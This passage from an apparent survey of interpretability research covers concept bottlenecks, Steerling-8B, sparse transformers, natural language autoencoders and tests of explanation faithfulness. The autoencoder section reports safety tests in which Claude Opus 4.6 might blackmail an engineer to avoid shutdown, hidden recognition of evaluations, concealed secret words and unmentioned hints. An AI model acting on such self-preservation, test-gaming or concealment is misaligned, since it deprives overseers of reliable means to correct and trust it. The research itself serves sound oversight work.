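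Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age. For example, three short rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Many models often fit the same data almost equally well, and Rudin thought a readable one was likely to be among them. This abundance is also a problem for post hoc methods. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that another training run might produce an equally accurate network with a different explanation for the same output.

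Kim and colleagues had already defended the post hoc route on practical grounds, because replacing a model that already works well may be costly. Another objection is that images and text don't come as meaningful quantities, and nobody can write a few rules about pixels that recognise a bird. Rudin responded by designing neural networks with readable steps, such as comparing parts of a bird with parts of birds in the training pictures. But a step that looks readable may not be faithful, as the dispute over attention showed, so these networks need testing too.

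### Concept bottlenecks

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed a design of this kind in 2020, the concept bottleneck model. One part of the model predicts a list of named concepts *c* from the input *x*, and another predicts the answer *y* from the concepts alone:

*x* → *c* → *y*

Training a model with built-in concepts requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer. Suppose a model grades arthritis in knee X-rays as 2 × (bone spurs) + 1 × (narrowed joint). It predicts 0.9 for spurs and 0.2 for narrowing, so the grade is 2.0. A doctor who sees that the "spur" is only a flaw in the image can set its value to 0, and the grade falls to 0.2. The correction applies only to this X-ray, since the model's weights stay the same.

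Corrections can go wrong because of leakage, which occurs when a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't cover. Suppose a model has the single concept "striped" and must distinguish zebras from tigers. It could learn to assign 0.8 to zebras and 0.9 to tigers, and to answer "tiger" above 0.85. The model would be perfectly accurate, although stripes alone can't distinguish the two animals. If a user raised a zebra's value to 1 because it is clearly striped, the answer would change to "tiger".

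Koh and colleagues could reduce leakage by training the two parts separately, with the second part learning from the true concept labels. But then the answer can use only what the listed concepts cover. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a compromise that adds an unnamed channel for information the named concepts don't cover and trains the model to keep information about the named concepts out of that channel. This can preserve accuracy, but the named concepts explain less of the answer as it depends more on the extra channel.

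Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, do not use a fixed list of concepts. A multimodal language model writes a caption for each image, and a classifier receives only this caption. They call the design leakage-free by construction because visual features can reach the classifier only through the text. The captioning model is still a black box, so a user can read what the classifier relied on but not why the caption mentioned it.

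### A language model with named concepts

General text needs a far longer list of concepts than X-rays do. The company Guide Labs generated the list automatically for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a language model tagged about 44 million passages. Programs then grouped the 14 million distinct tags, removed incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. Another model labeled the training text with these concepts.

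People rated how well names fitted the typical words of a small sample of 34 concepts, without knowing who or what had written them. Automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. In an earlier test with 100 concepts, however, people judged that the typical words clearly formed a recognisable concept in only 55% of responses.

Steerling-8B's bottleneck comes just before its output layer. It splits the final activations *h* into three parts:

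*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

Here *k* is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, *u* is a similar sum for about 101,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and *ε* is the remainder. The score of a possible next token is the dot product of *h* with that token's weights *w*, so it splits the same way:

*h* · *w* = *k* · *w* + *u* · *w* + *ε* · *w*

Each concept's share of *k* · *w* or *u* · *w* is its contribution to the token.

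The training loss rewards correct predictions of both tokens and named concepts. The concept labels apply to whole passages, so the loss uses the probability that a concept occurs at least once, 1 − Π(1 − *p*ₜ), where *p*ₜ is the predicted probability at token *t*. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 and the rest have 0, the result is 0.75. Other terms in the loss train *u* to account for what the named concepts miss and discourage overlap between *k* and *u*. To limit leakage, the developers at first fed the labelled concepts to the output layer in place of the predicted ones, then phased this out.

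The split is always exact, but this alone is no evidence that it is informative. Since *ε* is defined as whatever is left, the three parts would add up to *h* even if *k* and *u* were random. The developers therefore measure how much of the score comes from concepts:

concept contribution = (|*k* · *w*| + |*u* · *w*|) / (|*k* · *w*| + |*u* · *w*| + |*ε* · *w*|)

The average was about 88% for the base model. This figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it does not show how much of the output people can explain with the named ones. It can also be high when concepts cancel each other out. If the concept terms are 5 and −5 and the remainder is 1, the concept contribution is 10/11, or 91%, even though the total score of 1 equals the remainder's contribution.

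Removing the remainder is a more direct test. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the model's predictions on these tasks seem to depend mostly on *k* and *u*. The unnamed concepts in *u* may be harder to understand than the named ones, though. In Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, coherence scores centred on 0.20 to 0.30 for unnamed concepts and 0.35 to 0.45 for named ones, although the two sets of scores overlapped substantially.

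### What the concepts cost, and whether they give control

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, called the performance lost by adding the concept module a "fixed tax". They trained models of several sizes with and without the module, and found that both kinds improved at similar rates with more computing power. Their version had no remainder. In later trials with models of about 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the remainder reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from about 36% to 31%, so the developers kept it in Steerling-8B.

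*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* repeated the comparison over a wider range and again found a small, roughly constant loss in performance from adding the module. But Steerling-8B was trained with about 760 times as much computing power as the largest models trained without the module, so the estimate of its loss is an extrapolation. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, but were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power as Steerling-8B. They also had different training data, so the differences in score don't isolate the effect of the concepts.

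At first, built-in directions did not give reliable control. The developers steered a late version of the model towards 72 concepts, and a judge model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2. Steering scored 1.07 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for quality. Naming and describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, a better balance. Some less frequent concepts never became active, however strong the steering. The developers attributed these problems to the model never having encountered steering in training. After they trained it to respond to steering, its scores rose to 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality.

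The concepts also explain only the last step of the computation. They can show that a "legal" concept made a word more likely, but not how the many earlier layers activated that concept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore promises answers to particular questions about an output rather than full transparency.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the computation itself readable. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. The share they kept shrank during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.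 The researchers supplied no list of concepts, so people still have to name what they find.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of connected parts) that could do it with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They froze each part outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only a circuit from the network severely damaged performance on its task.

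The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the explanation predicted errors on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

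Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. A circuit's size is also only a proxy for how well people understand it, and on harder tasks some parts still had several functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single connections and found that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, unlike those of dense models.

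Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, a much larger increase than Steerling-8B's concepts require. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models.

They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two networks at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a four-layer dense model and hand-picked signals, so it is unclear how often the method would work in larger models.

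## Translating a language model's activations into text

SAE features and named concepts describe an activation with items from a fixed list. Ordinary sentences can express much more, so researchers have trained language models to describe another model's activations in words. Anyone can read these descriptions, but they come from a second model that is also a black box, and much of the research in 2026 is about whether they are true.

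### Answering questions about an activation

*LatentQA* trains a language model, called a decoder, to answer open-ended questions about activations. The researchers generate training examples with known answers. For instance, they instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations during the conversation, and pair these with a question about the model's behaviour and the correct answer. The decoder outperformed competing probes on tasks such as uncovering a hidden system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model).

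Adam Karvonen and colleagues extended this approach in 2025 with activation oracles. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes an oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that takes activations as input alongside text. An oracle is usually trained to answer the LatentQA questions, do yes-or-no classification, and predict the tokens before or after the activation.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone, as any reader could. This makes a correct answer weaker evidence of what the model computed from the text. An oracle may also fail to report a concept that is present in the activation.

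The question put to an oracle can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simply rewording the questions shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a response to someone who wanted to bypass electronic locks, it made up an unrelated story about a memorable brand name.

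### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic therefore developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that needs no question. An NLA is a pair of language models. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*. An NLA resembles an SAE, but with text in place of the list of feature strengths. Training only compares *ĥ* with *h*, so nobody has to know what the activation means.

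Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation in place of one token's embedding, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* came from, which for the main Claude NLAs was two-thirds of the way through the model. It reads the text and applies a learned linear map plus a constant to its own last activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

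loss = E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Every activation is first rescaled to length 1. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with that of always answering with the average activation *h̄*:

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Suppose the only activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they are equally common. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If their reconstructions are (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), each has a squared error of 0.08, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

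An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, took the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" there. Claude was given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the activation. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

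In the main stage, the verbalizer writes new descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes those that lead to a small reconstruction error more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it learned in the warm start. The reconstructor also learns to recover the activations from the new descriptions. The NLAs trained for three Claude models had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

Training and using an NLA takes a lot of computing power. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the main stage of training ran for a day and a half on 16 specialised processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so describing every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Developers may not need a new NLA for every version of a model, however. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences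 with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned models without retraining, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. They also used an NLA to describe how a model's activations changed after it was trained to hide a secret word, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of the models they tested.

### Rewording and editing the text

The loss does not require the text to be readable or true, so the two models could develop a code in which, for example, paragraph order carries information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it and translating it into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The warm start probably helped, since some early runs without it produced garbled text even as the FVE rose.

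Another check was to edit the text and see whether Claude Opus 4.6 behaved accordingly. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference Δ between the results:

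*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house" instead. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

Since the edited text contained "mouse", the steering may simply have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. After the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than after steering in a random direction. But its behaviour in this setting depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

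Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model in ways that match those words. They are weaker evidence that the original text was accurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the difference carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had stated that even numbers incur a penalty.

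### Whether Claude recognised a test

Anthropic used NLAs on Opus 4.6 before releasing it, to trace faults to their causes and to check whether the model recognised safety tests without mentioning it. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It did not, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test, but the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

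Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make recognition more or less likely and checked whether the NLA's texts changed too. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and used a grader model to check the NLA's text for each token for signs of test awareness. If the grader found a sign in any of the 50 texts, they counted the model as aware of the test in that transcript. The grader's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 texts.

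They first compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of these 10 the model never expressed awareness in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. It was below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The grader flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

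In the second manipulation, the researchers steered the model along a direction computed from the difference between a prompt that described a test and a matching one that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards test awareness raised the measure and steering away from it lowered it. In the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

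The percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled. If each text had an independent 1% chance of triggering the grader, about 39% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 tokens sampled and about 10% with 10. The measure can also miss awareness that the model puts into words. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate of openly stated suspicion, apparently because few of the sampled tokens came from the short passages where the model stated it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

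All three results fit the view that Opus 4.6 recognised some tests, but Šekrst and Geld object that they also fit other explanations. An activation that represented only the artificial style of a prompt, or the format of a benchmark, would change in the same way under all three manipulations. The experiments therefore show that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and real use, but they don't show that it is a belief about being tested.

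Training a model to reveal when it recognises a test can provide firmer evidence. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to add the sign § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, while keeping this out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. The best activation oracle reached a median AUC of 0.632 on four data sets, and the best linear probe reached 0.661. (AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Neither was reliable, and the experiment did not include NLAs. The sign is also an imperfect label, because it mostly followed the cues of exam-style questions rather than suspicion about why someone was asking.

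### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld's main objection to the training goal is that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description that lists the apologetic words that trigger an activation and says its purpose is to break bad news gently. The list may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, replacing the stated purpose with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class would hardly change the score.

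NLA explanations contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a judge model to compare the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the input text with the text itself. About 64% of claims about themes were true, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. The false claims were usually related to the subject. For a passage on Korean history, one explanation included a historical source that fits the topic but did not appear in the passage. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

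In the summer of 2026, two researchers used Qwen2.5-7B to test how much the truth of the text matters for reconstruction. They trained one NLA normally and another with a warm start on deliberately false descriptions. After the warm start, the normal NLA had an FVE of 0.61 and the other had 0.33. After reinforcement learning, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.70 and 0.68, although a judge model still found 99.3% of the second NLA's claims implausible. The normal NLA made more plausible claims, but their share fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

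Training did remove irrelevant material. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every warm-start description, it disappeared from the NLA's texts within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every input, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim can help if it varies with the input. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the input correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. The Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of about 0.61, yet its claims were true far more often. A higher FVE therefore does not guarantee truer text, although the rates of true claims are only roughly comparable because different judges graded the two models.

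Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the input text also contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims from the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. When they trained new NLAs for three open models, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate.

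The texts were still useful. A judge model given only these texts could pick the real continuation of the input from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one example, the input gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's text correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis" and then "Scott Gellell".

### What reconstruction can and cannot check

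*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims by changing one at a time and measuring the effect on reconstruction. For the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. This figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. A related check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dingeto's probes recovered the general subject from an activation about three times as well as specific facts, so the NLA's text may contain invented details because many of the specific facts are not in the activation.

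Dingeto also found private codes in small models trained on artificial stories, where the correct description was always known. These codes are false statements that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored them. Paraphrasing may not expose such a code, since a good paraphrase keeps the false statement.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule out texts that mislead people who read them literally. Suppose the verbalizer, which turns activations into text, swaps "cat" and "dog" in every text, and the reconstructor, which turns text back into activations, reverses the swap. Every reconstruction stays the same, but anyone who reads the texts literally will be misled.

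Denamganaï then measured what a reader can learn from the texts. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account of some aspect of it and eight false versions with one or two details changed. A judge model tried to pick the true account using only the NLA's text. The gain was the judge's improvement over its score with a text from the wrong conversation, divided by the largest improvement possible. For example, if the judge scored 0.56 with the wrong text and 0.615 with the right one, the gain would be 0.055/0.44, or about 12%. The gain was about 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92 to 100% when the judge read the transcript instead. The Qwen texts were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account came from, with gains of 58 to 74%, than for separating true accounts from false ones.

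Anyone with the transcript can already read what is in it, so it matters more whether NLAs reveal anything else. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with hints and tested whether a hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA's texts never mentioned the hint.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The activations therefore contained information that the model could not report when asked. The advantage may be limited to weaker models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the documents alone. Scores on all their tests improved in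 the first 100 training steps. With longer training, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model had solved mathematics problems, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

### How to read the texts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read NLA texts for their themes and not to rely on individual details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true, so they deserve more weight. Users can check claims about the input against the input itself. They should treat claims about the model's reasoning as hypotheses to test with another method, such as steering or a search of the training data.

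Šekrst and Geld accept this advice but argue that it works best for ordinary faults, where engineers need it least because they can test an explanation in other ways. If an explanation describes a hidden goal or an unspoken suspicion, there may be no independent check, so the engineer must rely on the themes alone. Recurrence is also weaker evidence in these cases, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish its value only for claims about the input.

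### Training for truer descriptions

The most direct remedy is to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which a judge model did this, and the texts became substantially more accurate. When they used such a reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the normal NLA had wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the reward throughout produced the phrase "likely university setting". The judge also ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them.

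Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of these, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0). The description therefore doesn't reduce the expected squared error of the best guess, and the standard loss doesn't reward it. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), "horizontal" indicates that the original was (1, 0). The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 81–84% to 72–73% for two other models.

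Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes the model under study. During training, simple linear readers try to predict chosen content from its activations, and their error counts towards the model's own loss:

loss = language-modelling loss + *w* · readers' loss

The model learns to keep the chosen content easy to read, as a concept bottleneck does, but it doesn't have to route its answers through that content. In the artificial stories, new NLAs then described the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. Results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. A new linear probe could read the chosen content with an AUC of at least 0.95, compared with about 0.8 without RECAP, but a new verbalizer described it correctly only 44 to 46% of the time.

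The probe can also check the verbalizer's claims, and it ranked true ones above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the ordinary model. However, developers have to choose the content in advance and train the model on it, so an auditor can't apply RECAP to a finished model without changing it. In the Pythia experiment, the content was which words occurred in a text. Labels for that are easy to produce, but nobody has comparable labels for a hidden goal.

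## Testing whether explanations help people predict a model

Someone who understands why a model gave an answer should be able to predict its answers to other inputs. Simulatability tests rely on this. They compare people's predictions with the model's actual answers, so the experimenter doesn't need to know the true explanation.

### Measuring the gain

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, participants study examples with explanations and then predict the model's outputs for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output for an altered version of that input. Participants first make the same predictions without explanations, which gives a baseline:

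gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose participants predict 60 of 100 outputs correctly without explanations and 70 with them. The gain is 0.1 and the normalised gain is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so the explanations removed a quarter of the errors. If the number of correct predictions instead rises from 90 to 95, the gain is only 0.05 but the normalised gain is 0.5.

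Such tests are easy to get wrong. LIME's explanations include an estimate of the model's output, so participants need to be tested on inputs that weren't explained to them. Participants may also answer the question themselves instead of predicting the model's answer. If a model is right 90% of the time, a participant who knows the right answers can predict 90% of its outputs without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs on which the model was right only half the time.

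### Few explanations helped

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from students with some training in computer science or statistics, who predicted the outputs of networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people in census records by whether they earned more than $50,000. The students received one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, a rule that nearly guarantees the output (Anchor), a similar known example (a prototype), a series of edits that would change the output, or a combination of all four.

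LIME raised people's accuracy by 11 percentage points on the census data but by only 1 point on the reviews. Prototypes raised it by 9.5 points in counterfactual tests but didn't help in forward tests. No other improvement was statistically significant, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate benefits. The two significant results are weak evidence, because Hase and Bansal reported 20 comparisons, and about one would reach significance by chance even if no explanation helped.

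One failure involved a review of "a bittersweet film" that the network classed as positive. Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" made a positive classification very likely. The altered review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet", along with other changes, and the network classed it as negative. The rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave participants no basis for predicting the network's output on the altered review.

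Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. LIME and the combination received the highest ratings, but the researchers found no evidence that a higher rating made a correct prediction more likely.

### Seeing the whole model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested an explanation that was completely faithful because it showed the entire model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Both versions predicted the same rounded prices for the ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

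People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its prices. But their own price estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. They would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had followed the model more closely, because its estimates were better than theirs.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it predicted a price that was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices closer to the national median.

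The likely reason is information overload. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the coefficients also corrected mistakes better in the third experiment, where everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model. The evidence comes from very few odd apartments and from lay participants, but it shows that people who can predict a model may still not notice when it is wrong.

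### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used 950 participants to test explanations from Grad-CAM and from three image classifiers designed to be interpretable. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and an explanation of the classifier's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was right. The study hid the species names so that participants could not rely on their knowledge of birds. Depending on the method, participants believed 66 to 76% of the correct predictions and 54 to 67% of the wrong ones.

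In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM heat maps, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the classifier's own prediction was right. When it was wrong, they chose correctly 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing, so the heat maps did little to help them correct the classifier's mistakes.

Participants found even a simple rule hard to apply by eye. BagNet, one of the interpretable classifiers, always predicts the class whose heat map shows the most evidence. When participants saw four of its heat maps, they identified the predicted class only 50% of the time, even for photographs that BagNet classified correctly.

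The study had no group without explanations, because those participants would have had nothing to base their answers on. It therefore shows that people believed many wrong predictions that came with explanations, but not how much the explanations added to that belief. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also argues that the study presented prototype-based classifiers in a way that did not reflect how they work, for instance by hiding the strength of each match. This may explain some of the poor results.

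### Interpretability as information gained

Mukhopadhyay (2018), in *A Theory of Diagnostic Interpretation in Supervised Classification*, defines interpretability without human participants. A known model A, which could represent a radiologist's way of making decisions, queries a black box B and adjusts its own rules to match B's answers. If *H* is the uncertainty about B before the queries and *H*′ is the uncertainty afterwards, then

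interpretability = (*H* − *H*′) / *H*

The normalised gain has the same form, with the rate of wrong predictions in place of uncertainty. Mukhopadhyay calculates the uncertainty from the fraction *f* of inputs on which A and B disagree:

*H* = *f* log₂(1/*f*) + (1 − *f*) log₂(1/(1 − *f*))

In one example, A and B disagree on 4 of 34 possible images, so *f* is 4/34 and *H* is about 0.52 bits. If A corrects its rules for all four images, *H*′ is 0 and the interpretability is 1. If one disagreement remains, *H*′ is about 0.19 bits and the interpretability is about 0.63.

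Because a radiologist can query a network only a limited number of times, a second version of the definition subtracts a penalty for each image queried. A black box is then interpretable to the extent that an observer can learn how it decides from a few well-chosen queries. The result depends on A as well as B, so the same network may be interpretable to one observer and not to another. It does not depend on whether B's answers are correct.

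Oddly, the formula gives the same *H* whether A and B disagree on 90% of inputs or on 10%. This makes some sense for yes-or-no answers, because an observer who is nearly always wrong could do well by reversing every prediction. But an observer who doesn't know they are nearly always wrong would be misled. Mukhopadhyay tested the definition only on small artificial images and left open whether the score matches what radiologists find interpretable.

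### Asking a language model why it answered

With a language model, a user can get an explanation without any special tool by asking for one. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested such self-explanations with counterfactual questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Precision is the share of such expectations that turn out to be correct:

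precision = (expectations that match the model's answers) / (questions for which the explanation implies an answer)

They also measured generality, which is higher when an explanation implies answers to a wider variety of questions. If an explanation implies no answer to a question, that question doesn't count towards precision.

GPT-4's explanations of its answers to yes-or-no questions had a precision of 81 to 84%. In one failure, it answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, explaining that people in a mostly Muslim country rarely eat pork. This implies that pork belly would be hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered no when asked. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations (correlation of about 0.01 to 0.02), so training a model to give explanations that people like may not make them more informative.

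Chen, Zhong and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between reasoning written before the answer, called a chain of thought, and a justification written afterwards. One might have expected the chain of thought to be more precise, because it can influence the answer.

### Planting a hint

In another test, the experimenter asks the model a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer A. If the hint changes the answer, the experimenter knows one reason for it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. If the explanation omits the hint, a reader would not expect the answer to change when the hint is removed.

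In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues in a prompt could influence a model's answers without appearing in its chain of thought. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. In 2025, Anthropic tested how often reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, mention hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

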